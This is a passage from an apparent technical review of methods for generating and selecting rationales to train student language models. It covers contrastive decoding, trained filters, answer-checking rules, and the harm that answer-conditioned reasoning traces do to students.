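The largest gain was about eight points, for the 30B model. At β = 1, which corresponds to Wang and colleagues' formula, the 65B model did worse than with greedy decoding, while the three smaller models still improved on it, by margins that ranged from slight to clear. The best strength could be different for a contrast between two answers, but β is worth tuning, and 0.5 is a reasonable starting value.

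One of O'Brien and Lewis's variants is closer to Wang and colleagues' design because its amateur was the expert model itself, prompted with incorrect worked examples. This raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.6 points. The incorrect examples didn't weaken the model enough, since the 65B model still solved 41.3% of the problems with them, compared with 51.2% with correct ones. A wrong answer in the prompt may change a rationale more than wrong examples change a calculation, but these results show that contrasting two prompts can have little effect.

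The most relevant finding for rationales is that contrastive decoding reused fewer words from the question, which O'Brien and Lewis measured in 26,000 sampled solutions. The solutions were about as long as before, so the model was replacing copied text rather than adding to it. This is encouraging because a vacuous rationale is largely copied text.

They also report that contrastive decoding missed fewer reasoning steps, but the evidence is weak. In a manual check of 100 problems, missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, while arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance.

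The method lowered accuracy slightly on plain arithmetic and by about two points on each of two factual recall tests. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell for all four models, by 0.4 to 3.6 points, and on StrategyQA the changes ranged from −1.1 to +2.0 points. Wang and colleagues used both datasets, but their teacher didn't need to find the answers. The loss in factual recall is more worrying for rationales, because Wang and colleagues' human raters did not judge whether the rationales were true.

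The amateur's size and training also matter. A fully trained 7B amateur lowered the 65B model's GSM8K accuracy to 49.9%, but an early checkpoint of the same 7B model raised it to 57.0%. The contrast seems to require an amateur that makes the expert's mistakes more often and has few of its strengths. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that the 1.5B amateur added only 3.25% to the computation, compared with roughly 100% for a second run of the 65B model.

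### Contrastive methods in 2025 and 2026

Contrastive decoding has since become a large family of methods. The survey *Beyond Tokens* describes versions that contrast two models, two prompts, an early and a late layer of one model, or an original and a distorted image. One version, context-aware decoding, compares a model's probabilities with and without a supporting document, much like contrasting the gold answer with an empty one.

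The most serious criticism comes from work on models that describe images. These models sometimes mention objects that are not there, and several contrastive methods are meant to prevent this. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes nearly all of the gains to the plausibility cut-off, which makes sampling behave like greedy decoding. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, reached a similar conclusion for image captions. When they replaced the contrast with random noise of about the same size, the scores stayed the same or improved.

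Bendre and colleagues also tested the contrast on questions about whether an object was in the picture. The contrast was meant to lower the score of "yes" more when the object was absent than when it was present. With a noisy version of the image as the contrast, the score fell more for the false "yes" than for the correct one in only 52.3% of comparisons, where chance gives 50%. With a misleading instruction in the prompt instead, it did so in 63.9%.

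The cut-off cannot explain Wang and colleagues' result in the same way, because they compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding. If a method always takes the top-scoring token and has a cut-off but no contrast, it is identical to greedy decoding. O'Brien and Lewis also tested the cut-off alone with sampling, and it did not improve majority votes over many sampled solutions, while the full method did.

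Greedy rationales are often poor, so any shift away from the most probable words might improve them, even one unrelated to the answer. Wang and colleagues did not test this possibility. A good control would replace their log ratios with random noise of the same size, apply the same cut-off to both versions, and have people rate the rationales without knowing which version produced them. If the noise produced as many supportive rationales, the gold answer's effect on the probabilities would not explain the improvement.

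Results for reasoning models are more positive, but they concern accuracy. In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the contrast only where the model is unsure of the next token. For the second run, they replace the tokens the model was most confident about with meaningless placeholders. This raised the accuracy of three Qwen3 models on four mathematics contests by 1.7 to 5 points over ordinary sampling. Each contest has only about 30 problems, which the models attempted eight times, so any single gain could be due to chance, but accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons. Tang and colleagues chose the settings on one of the contests, which biases the results there upward, and they did not test the method on everyday questions.

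Other researchers have also used contrastive decoding to generate training data, as Wang and colleagues did. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a teacher with the same model before it learned to follow instructions, and trains students on the output. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) contrasts a better and a worse model to generate text for training new models from scratch. Both keep Li and colleagues' cut-off, but neither contrasts two answers to the same question, so they don't show whether Wang and colleagues' method would still help with a current teacher.

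Recent work also contrasts instructions about how to reason. *DoubtLess* (2026) compares a prompt that asks for brief reasoning with one that asks for verbose reasoning, and favours the tokens that the brief one makes more probable. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes a similar comparison but uses the difference in log-probability to train the model. The trained model needs no second run in use, because the contrast has already changed its weights.

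Several training methods use almost the same contrast as the one with an empty answer. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) and *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026), one model processes the same reasoning with and without extra information, such as a reference solution, and training makes the version without the information more like the version with it. Shen and colleagues found that, in mathematical reasoning, having the solution made words such as "Given" and "holds" more probable and "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" much less probable.

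Words such as "Wait" often introduce a check or a second attempt, and training against them lowered accuracy. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% on five mathematics benchmarks after ordinary reinforcement learning, 30.6% after training towards the version with the solution, and 65.7% when Shen and colleagues reversed the sign and trained away from it. A two-sentence rationale about strawberries doesn't need "Wait", so this result is little evidence against using the contrast for short explanations. But in long reasoning traces, contrastive decoding with the gold answer would probably suppress the same words, and a student model trained on those traces would have fewer examples of how to notice and correct a mistake.

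## Sampling several rationales and selecting the best

Contrastive decoding doesn't work with services that return only finished text, but their users can still ask for several rationales and keep the best one. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-3 and found that a single greedy explanation was better on average than a single sampled one, and that sampling helped only when there was a way to pick out the good samples.

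### One greedy explanation and four samples

For each question, GPT-3 wrote one explanation by greedy decoding and four by sampling. Three raters then voted on whether each explanation was acceptable. The table shows how often all three said yes:

| | Commonsense questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy explanation | 46.3% | 31.5% |
| Sampled explanation | 25.1% | 11.3% |
| At least one of the five | 79.5% | 51.2% |

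Greedy decoding is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one explanation and can't check it. The order stays the same if two votes out of three are enough. On the commonsense questions, 77.9% of greedy explanations and 50.5% of samples then pass, and at least one of the five passes for 97.7% of questions.

The last row overstates the benefit of sampling, because raters' votes depend partly on chance. Suppose all five explanations are equally mediocre, and any rater would accept any of them with probability 0.6. All three raters accept a given explanation with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22. At least one of the five gets all three votes with probability 1 − 0.784⁵, or about 0.70. A question can therefore seem to have one good explanation among five when none is better than the others. No selector can predict which votes will go an explanation's way by chance, so none could reach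 79.5% in practice.

Drawing more samples would also bring diminishing gains. If a sixth explanation succeeded at the average rate, it would provide an acceptable explanation for a quarter of the 20.5% of commonsense questions that still lack one, adding about five points. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since the remaining questions are likely to be harder.

### A filter trained on raters' votes

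To choose among the five, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a filter. They collected votes on five explanations for each of 991 more commonsense questions and 1,000 more sentence pairs. They then trained T0-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to read a question, its gold answer and an explanation, and to predict whether the explanation was acceptable. An explanation counted as acceptable in training if at least two raters had accepted it, because this worked best in early experiments. In the test, the filter scored all five explanations and returned the one with the highest score. The table shows how often all three raters had accepted the explanation that each selector returned:

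| Selector | Commonsense questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Filter that reads only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Highest probability according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Upper bound | 82.0% | 52.4% |

Across the 250 commonsense questions, the full filter did better than selection by probability about 20 more times than it did worse. This closed about a quarter of the gap to the upper bound.

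The 52.0% acceptance rate for choosing by probability and the 46.3% for greedy explanations seem to come from different rounds of rating, although the paper doesn't say so. Choosing by probability returns the greedy explanation for all but seven questions, so even if all seven replacements had turned a failure into a success, the rate would have risen only to 49.1%. The overall acceptance rates also differ. The first table implies that all three raters accepted 29.3% of the commonsense explanations, but in the filter's test data they accepted 397 of 1,250, or 31.8%. The filter's 59.9% should therefore be compared with 52.0%, since comparing it with 46.3% would inflate the gain from about 8 points to almost 14.

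A filter given the explanation without the question or the answer did much better than random choice. Raters' approval therefore depends a good deal on features of the explanation itself, such as grammar and general plausibility. A filter trained on their votes learns to score explanations with these features highly, whether or not they support the answer.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also had new raters judge the test explanations for the sentence pairs, to check whether the filter had only learned the first group's preferences. They describe the results as comparable, but the filter's lead over choosing by probability fell from 6.7 points to 3.4. The smaller lead amounts to eight or nine questions out of 250, so the benefit on this task is uncertain.

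Raters received $0.20 for judging five explanations, so collecting one vote on each explanation for 991 questions costs about $200 before fees, and collecting three costs about $600. A filter trained on single votes reached 57.4% on the commonsense questions and 38.5% on the sentence pairs, so one vote per explanation is enough for a first version.

The filter may be more useful for building training data than these figures suggest. Wiegreffe and colleagues had to return an explanation for every question, but someone building a dataset can drop questions that have no good one. The filter's usefulness then depends on how well it ranks explanations across all questions. Average precision measures this, and reaches 100% if every acceptable explanation ranks above every unacceptable one. The filter scored 64.0% on the commonsense questions, compared with 45.6% for GPT-3's own probabilities.

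### What the selected explanations gained and lost

The filter replaced the greedy explanation for 156 of the 250 commonsense questions and 91 of the 250 sentence pairs. Raters judged the old and new explanations for these questions on the same seven qualities as before. The approximate shares of "yes" votes, again converted from rounded means, were:

| Quality | Commonsense, greedy | Commonsense, selected | Pairs, greedy | Pairs, selected |
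|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | 55% | 85% | 50% | 75% |
| Supports the answer | 75% | 95% | 40% | 75% |
| Acceptable | 65% | 80% | 25% | 55% |
| Grammatical | 100% | 90% | 95% | 85% |

The selected explanations were much better than the greedy ones on the two qualities where greedy decoding is weakest, but the greedy explanations were more grammatical and, on the commonsense questions, slightly more factual. The selected explanations are therefore a better choice for training data if someone checks the facts.

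This comparison overstates the filter's effect for two reasons. It includes only questions for which the filter rejected the greedy explanation, and those explanations were worse than average. Wiegreffe and colleagues also did not collect these ratings for randomly chosen samples. Sampling alone may have added new information, since it picks less predictable words. The filter was trained on acceptability votes, which had almost no correlation with new information, so it probably did not produce the whole gain in new information.

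One of the filter's recorded mistakes shows how noisy its target was. In the question, some hardcovers were especially tall, so someone removed a shelf from something to make room. The gold answer is "bookcase". The filter chose an explanation that tall books need extra vertical space, which would require removing an upper shelf. At least one of the three raters rejected it, but all three accepted the most probable explanation, that bookcases are tall and, if full of hardcovers, "might need to be removed to make room for other things". The filter's choice counted as an error even though it gives a better reason for the answer.

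### Checking the final answer

The simplest selector keeps a rationale if it ends in the gold answer. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) used this check to build training sets of 20,000 examples for each of 18 datasets, with rationales from GPT-3.5. The check takes almost no compute and removes rationales that support the wrong answer.

Checking that a rationale ends in the gold answer doesn't detect rationales that are empty or irrelevant but end correctly. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) examined misinformation-detection rationales that had already passed such a check, and measured how much each step contributed to the prediction. Many rationales still contained useless or harmful steps, and others did not contain enough to support the label. The check is even weaker if the teacher has seen the gold answer, because the teacher can copy it into the last line.

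When the gold answer is wrong, the check favours rationales that defend it. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model two questions, "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?", with the wrong label "unmatched". The model wrote that both ask for the meaning of a word, but that a broader context might require more precise wording, and concluded that they don't match. This rationale would pass the check, so they cleaned the labels before generating any rationales. Three language models voted on each label, and people reviewed cases in which the vote disagreed with the original.

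### Rules about wording

When a teacher model is given the answer, its rationale sometimes refers to that fact, for example by stating that the evidence "supports the given label". A student trained on such text would learn to refer to a label it doesn't have. This problem differs from label leakage, and the two need separate rules.

Shi and colleagues searched for phrases of the first kind in their collection of 252,507 Chinese rationales, all written with the label in the prompt. About 50 in every 10,000 rationales contained one, and annotators deleted or rewrote those sentences. At that rate, the whole collection would need about 1,260 corrections, few enough to make by hand. But a keyword search finds only the phrases on its list, so the true number could be higher.

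Others try to prevent the problem through the prompt. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the label but told it not to use "Yes/No", "True/False" or synonyms in its explanation. This instruction targets label leakage and needs only one rationale per question. *DrugReason* (2026), which concerns new uses for existing drugs, never shows the generator the label. Fixed rules then remove empty or malformed outputs, explicit label fields and outputs that contain only an answer.

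The most elaborate set of rules comes from Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), in *Minerva*, who train models to match descriptions of security threats to standard identifiers. If a model fails to get a question fully right in eight attempts, a slowly updated copy of it sees the answer and writes four rationales. Those that end in the correct answer must then pass four more checks:

- The rationale contains no phrase that refers to a provided answer or reference.
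- The reasoning has at least 100 characters.
- The reasoning shares at least a few words with the task description and the reference text.
- The text does not repeat itself too much.

These rules would need changes for short commonsense rationales. GPT-3's remark that the bladder is empty after peeing has only 35 characters, so the length rule would rightly reject it. But the rule would also reject a good rationale, "Eggs and cheese come from animals, and vegans eat nothing that does". The word-overlap rule rejects text unrelated to the question, but a restatement of the question easily passes. None of the four rules checks whether a statement is true.

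### Language models as selectors

Alam and colleagues add a small classifier to catch what the rules miss, and keep the rationale it scores highest. They trained it on rationales that all had correct final answers and that a language model had judged good or bad. The judge checked for faults such as unsupported claims, incoherence and signs that the writer had seen the answer. On 12,800 validation examples, half of them good, the classifier agreed with the judge 82.6% of the time. This figure does not measure how often people would agree with either.

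It accepted 84% of the good rationales but also 19% of the bad ones. If only a quarter of the candidates were good, about 40% of those it accepted would be bad. Of the bad rationales it accepted, 61.2% revealed that the writer had seen the answer or the reference text, the fault the phrase rule is meant to catch. In one of them, the model wrote that a piece of malware's behaviour "aligns with the definition of techniques that involve modifying the operating system". The judge took this as a sign that the model had the definitions in front of it, but an analyst who had memorised them might have written the same sentence.

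Using a large model as the judge avoids the errors that a small classifier adds, but takes more compute per rationale. *Context-CoT* (2026) has six teachers write one candidate each, removes malformed ones with simple rules, and then has a judge check the answer and the reasoning against a rubric. A last step selects among the remaining candidates to suit the student. Applying the simple rules first makes sense because it leaves fewer candidates for the judge to check. The judge still misses unfaithfulness and any false statement that it also classifies as true.

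### Whether selection helps the student

Rationales that look better don't necessarily produce a better student. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data for reasoning models in mathematics, code and science. They compared methods by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples from each. They tried many ways of verifying and filtering the teacher's answers, including majority votes and checks by a language model, but none improved the student significantly. Keeping several answers to each question did help, because it produced at least 16 times as many training examples from the same questions.

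*OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports a similar result for questions about images and text. Filtering its data by length or difficulty made the trained model worse, which the paper attributes to a loss of variety, so it kept all 583,000 examples.

One result suggests, however, that rationales unrelated to their questions can be worse for a student than none. Xu and colleagues trained models to answer questions directly, with the teacher's rationales as extra material during training. With matching rationales, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 87.5% on seven language tasks, compared with 86.0% without any rationales. When they shuffled the rationales so that each was paired with the wrong question, the average fell to 82.5%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the corresponding averages were 81.6%, 78.4% and 65.1%. These are single runs, and more than half of each drop from matching to shuffled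 rationales came from one task. Shuffling is also far more destructive than the occasional irrelevant sentence.

How much to filter therefore depends on how bad the unfiltered rationales are. With long traces from a strong reasoning model, keeping several per question is a better starting point than choosing one. With a teacher like GPT-3, whose samples all three raters accepted only a quarter of the time, keeping everything would fill the training set with poor explanations. For short rationales from a current teacher, a small trial can show whether selection helps by comparing a student trained on randomly chosen rationales with one trained on selected rationales, using the same questions and number of rationales for both.

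## What it costs to show the generator the answer

Selection needs at least one good rationale to choose from, and on hard problems a model may never write one. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) simulates an extreme case. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems but stayed at 0.0% on hard ones, because it almost never found a correct solution to learn from. Many pipelines therefore show the model the gold answer when its own attempts fail. These rationales end with the correct answer, but training a student model on them can make it much worse at solving problems.

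### Why pipelines show the answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe an early version of the practice in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, use greedy decoding to write a rationale and then an answer for each training question. They kept the rationales that ended in the gold answer, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. This loop stalls once the model solves no new problems, because failed problems add nothing to the training data.

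"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" marked the gold answer in the prompt for each problem the model failed, then asked the model for another rationale. Rationales that reached the gold answer were added to the training data without the mark, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. On CommonsenseQA, this raised the share of training questions with a usable rationale from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, the model produced usable rationales from marked answers for only 0.5% of the questions, and accuracy hardly changed (10.1% without marked answers, 10.7% with them).

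Removing the mark before training is essential. In the simulation, a model trained with the full rationale and answer in its prompt fell to 1%, which is chance level, when both were removed.

Zelikman and colleagues tried drawing more samples at a higher temperature instead of showing the generator the answer. This produced worse models, because more of the samples reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Generating ten samples also takes about ten times as long as generating one.

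Some odd rationales passed the check on the final answer. In one question, a squirrel ran up to its home, and the model had to say where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded "tree". Another question asks where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France. A model that had seen marked answers during training argued for the airport and then concluded "train station", which was the marked answer.

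Pipelines from 2026 still work this way. *ReMedi* (2026), which trains models to make clinical predictions, gives the model the correct label for queries it got wrong. It then drops any rationale that mentions being given the label, and discards queries the model still gets wrong. Alam and colleagues also give their security models the answer only after the models have tried and failed.

### The same problems with and without the answer

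*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, measures how answer-conditioned traces affect a student model. Qwen3-8B wrote two traces for each mathematics problem under each of two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other added the gold answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. Lee and colleagues kept the first correct trace from each prompt and used only the 935 problems that had a correct trace from both.

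They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings, one on the answer-blind traces and one on the answer-conditioned traces. Neither student saw the gold answer in its prompt. The table shows their accuracy (%), averaged over three training runs:

| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2025 (hard competition problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
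| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |

The loss on MATH-500 was between 15.6 and 16.6 points in all three runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two students did equally well on the easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels, but the gap was about 20 points on the two hardest.

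Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any training. Training on the answer-blind traces therefore produced no measurable improvement on this test, while training on the answer-conditioned traces lowered the score substantially, even though all of those traces were correct.

The answer-conditioned traces were also shorter for 732 of the 935 problems, so the student trained on them may have done worse because it saw less reasoning. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its counterpart, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained another student. The new student scored 95.0%, which rules out length as the main cause.

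The damaged student gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems within the token limit, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. On problems that both answered, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. Although it had trained on shorter traces, it wrote longer ones in the test, averaging 17,882 characters against 13,884. Lee and colleagues suggest that it kept writing without settling on an answer because it had never learned to derive an unknown one.

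### Seeing the answer or having to justify it

The answer-conditioned prompt shows the model the answer and asks it to argue towards that answer. Lee and colleagues separated the two by leaving the answer in the prompt and changing only the instruction. The derive-first instruction tells the model to work the problem out from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. Two neutral instructions, "final-check" and "out-of-band", don't ask the model to argue towards the answer either.

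| Instruction, with the answer visible | MATH-500 (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reason towards the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive first | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Final-check | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Out-of-band | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Most of the harm therefore comes from asking the generator to justify the answer. The derive-first instruction recovers 11.9 of the 16.2 points and requires changing only one sentence in the prompt.

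The losses for the two neutral instructions may be slight underestimates. Lee and colleagues trained those students with a different memory optimization, and an answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2% in its single run. Against that score, the losses are 2.5 and 1.9 points, still far below 16.2 points.

A neutral instruction may not be enough if the prompt contains a whole solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B a complete correct solution and asked it only to solve the original problem correctly. After training on 800 correct traces from this prompt, the model scored 65.5% on MATH-500, compared with 90.9% after training on 800 correct traces it had written without the solution and 92.2% before this training. The comparison does not control for trace length,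 which averaged about 2,000 tokens with the solution and 12,000 without it.

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to traces that express less uncertainty. They counted how often ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", appeared in traces for 100 problems. The average fell from 182.5 per trace when the model didn't see the solution to 8.8 when it saw all of it. When the model saw only the short write-up at the end of the solution, without the long thinking before it, the average was 159.8. The effect therefore depends on how much of the solution the model sees, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that showing only the answer does little harm.

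They also tested whether the missing words caused the drop in accuracy or only accompanied it. During reinforcement learning, they penalized the model each time it used one of the ten words. Its traces got shorter and its accuracy fell, though by less than when it learned from a copy of itself that could see the solution. Shen and colleagues also found that these words became less probable when a model could see a solution, so two groups now have evidence for this effect in mathematics.

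### Traces that state the answer early

Lee and colleagues looked for a sign of backward reasoning that a program can count. For each trace *c*, they found the first mention of the gold answer and expressed its position, pos(*c*), as a fraction of the reasoning, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The answer-first rate of a collection *C* is the share of traces that mention the answer in the first fifth:

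$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}[\text{pos}(c) < 0.2]$$

The rate was 26.6% for answer-blind traces, 47.4% for answer-conditioned traces, and 36.0% with the derive-first instruction. It is above zero for answer-blind traces because a model sometimes guesses correctly at once, and some answers are numbers that appear early anyway.

The students learned the habit of giving the answer early. On the 387 test problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the answer-first rate was 35.8% for the answer-blind student and 45.2% for the answer-conditioned one. Part of this gap arises because the answer-conditioned student writes longer traces, so the first fifth of a trace covers more text. When Lee and colleagues used a fixed number of characters instead, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

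To test whether mentioning the answer early lowers the student's accuracy, Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-conditioned traces into 438 that mention the answer in the first fifth and 497 that don't, and trained a student on each group. The student trained on early mentions scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and the other scored 86.2%. Because the two groups contain different problems, which could also explain the gap, they trained two more students on answer-blind traces for the same two sets of problems. These scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems accounts for only 0.8 of the 22 points in this run. Over three runs, the average gap after this correction was 16.9 points.

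Lee and colleagues deleted the line that first states the answer from each of the 438 early traces. This typically removed 302 characters, about 1.4% of the trace. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points that separated the early traces from their answer-blind counterparts. That is still lower than the score from answer-blind traces, but anyone who already has answer-conditioned traces can try the edit with a short script.

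### Predicting the loss for other models

The rise in a model's answer-first rate when it sees the answer also predicts how much its answer-conditioned traces will harm a student. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven more reasoning models, training each on its own traces. The last four columns show accuracy on MATH-500 and the loss in points.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Untrained | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss |
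|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
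| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

The correlation between the rise and the loss is 0.96. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99, and six of them come from a single training run. Lee and colleagues recorded predictions for four of the models before testing the students. Every prediction was too low, by 2.3 points on average. The researchers left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students collapsed to below 5%.

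Researchers can screen a teacher this way before training anything. They need only a sample of problems with known answers, one set of traces generated with the answer in the prompt and one without, and a program that finds the first mention of the answer.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 12 points from training on its answer-blind traces, so the small additional loss from showing it the answer does not mean that doing so is safe. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B seems to gain from both kinds of trace, but part of that gain may come from the student learning to give its answer in a form that Lee and colleagues' test accepts. Kim and colleagues measured 92.2% for the same untrained model, compared with 79.6% here.

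The harm also occurs when the teacher and student are different models. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points when it learned from Llama-Nemotron's traces and 10.2 when it learned from GLM's. Results were much less stable for a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B. It lost 6.9 points on average when it learned from Qwen3-8B's traces, losing 16.8 and 4.0 points in two runs and gaining 0.2 in the third.

In programming, the student's pass rate also fell, by 9.5 points on one test, MBPP+, when the generator's prompt contained the reference solution, even though every program in the training data had passed its checks.

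### Showing the answer only after failure

The main experiment used problems that Qwen3-8B could solve without help, while pipelines like *STaR* show the answer only for problems the model fails to solve. Lee and colleagues tested this case by adding answer-conditioned traces for the failed problems to the correct answer-blind ones, which made 45.8% of the training data answer-conditioned. The student scored 91.2% on MATH-500, compared with 95.2% for a student trained only on the answer-blind traces. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where 27.6% of the data was answer-conditioned, the mixed data lowered the score by 1.5 points.

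Zelikman and colleagues made nearly the same comparison with GPT-J on CommonsenseQA and found a gain of 3.7 points. But GPT-J scored 36.6% when it wrote rationales without any training, so extra questions could help it far more than they could help a model that already solves 95% of its test.

Alam and colleagues also report a gain. Across twelve security benchmarks, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 60.2 with their method and 56.0 with the same reinforcement learning but no answer-conditioned rationales. Not all of this gain comes from the reasoning, since training on the bare answers instead of the rationales gave an average of 57.8. Training on rationales without the quality filters also gave 57.8, so the rationales helped more than the bare answers only after filtering. Each result comes from a single training run.

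The type of task may explain much of the disagreement. Several of the security tasks require one label from a fixed list, such as 944 types of software weakness, so a model can improve by learning which label goes with which description. Kim and colleagues similarly note that training a model to match a version of itself that sees a solution had raised accuracy on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question, but lowered it on varied mathematics problems.

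### Greedy decoding and multiple-choice questions

Lee and colleagues sampled their traces at a temperature of 0.6, so they did not test whether greedy decoding would make the harm larger or smaller. *STaR* used greedy decoding, but with much shorter rationales and a much weaker model.

Lee and colleagues also found no loss on two multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the answer-blind student scored 37.6% and the answer-conditioned one 40.2%. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 54.8% and 54.0%. They conclude that the harm occurs only on tasks where a model has to derive the answer.

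According to the appendix, Lee and colleagues tested the same students as before on multiple-choice questions, after training them only on mathematics problems. The result shows that damage from mathematical traces did not spread to those tests, but it leaves open what happens to a student that learns from answer-conditioned rationales for multiple-choice questions. That case matters to anyone who works with CommonsenseQA or similar datasets, since most early studies of rationales used multiple-choice or yes/no questions. The best evidence on it is still the gain in *STaR*.

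The answer-first rate is also hard to apply to short rationales. The first fifth of a 20-word rationale is four words, and a good explanation may well open with the answer and then give the reason. A more informative test would be to put a different answer in the prompt and check whether the reason changes.

Answer-blind generation also has weaknesses on these datasets. A model that guesses on a yes/no question is right half the time, so many poor rationales pass a check of the final answer, a problem that Zelikman and colleagues left unsolved. The method also produces no usable rationales for gold answers that the model would not choose, such as "fight each other" for what people do when they find a good deal.

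For mathematics and code, the evidence favours generating traces without the answer and dropping problems the model can't solve. For short commonsense rationales, the derive-first instruction is a reasonable first choice when the prompt has to include the answer, but nobody seems to have tested it on this kind of rationale. A trial would need to train three student models on the same questions, one with rationales from a prompt that hides the answer, one with rationales from a prompt that asks the generator to justify the answer, and one with rationales from the derive-first instruction.

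## Making reasoning less dependent on a shown answer

The derive-first instruction changes one sentence in the prompt. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, by Peng, Chen and colleagues, goes further and has the generator write an outline before the reasoning that names the steps but leaves out their results. The paper also proposes three measures of how much a trace depends on an answer the generator could see.

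The "answer" here is a whole text rather than a single word such as "no". Peng and colleagues took 10,000 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had Qwen3-Max write a response to each and improve it over several rounds. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, then wrote reasoning that could have led to that response.

### Three measures of dependence

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's words that turn up in the trace. It covers only content words that are not already in the question, and rare words weigh more:

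$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\,\min(n_r(w), n_a(w))}{\sum_w \text{idf}(w)\,n_a(w)}$$

Here *n*ᵣ(*w*) and *n*ₐ(*w*) are the number of times the word *w* occurs in the trace and in the answer, and idf(*w*) is its weight. Suppose the answer to the omelette question is "No, eggs and cheese are animal products." "Cheese" is in the question, which leaves "eggs", "animal" and "products". If their weights are 3, 2 and 1, a trace that contains "eggs" and "animal" but not "products" scores (3 + 2)/6, or 0.83. The measure is of little use for short gold answers. If the answer is "no", or one of the choices listed in the question, there is usually no word left to count, and the score is defined as zero.

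Trajectory anchoring is the average drop in the model's uncertainty about the next token when the answer *a* is in the prompt:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[H(\cdot \mid q, r_{<i}) - H(\cdot \mid q, a, r_{<i})\big]$$

*H* is entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally probable. If the model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each without seeing the answer, the entropy is 1 bit. If seeing the answer changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy drops by 0.53 bits to 0.47. Peng and colleagues measured the drop at only five points in each trace to save computation. If the drops at the other four points were 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.07, the trace would score 0.20, the mean of the five drops.

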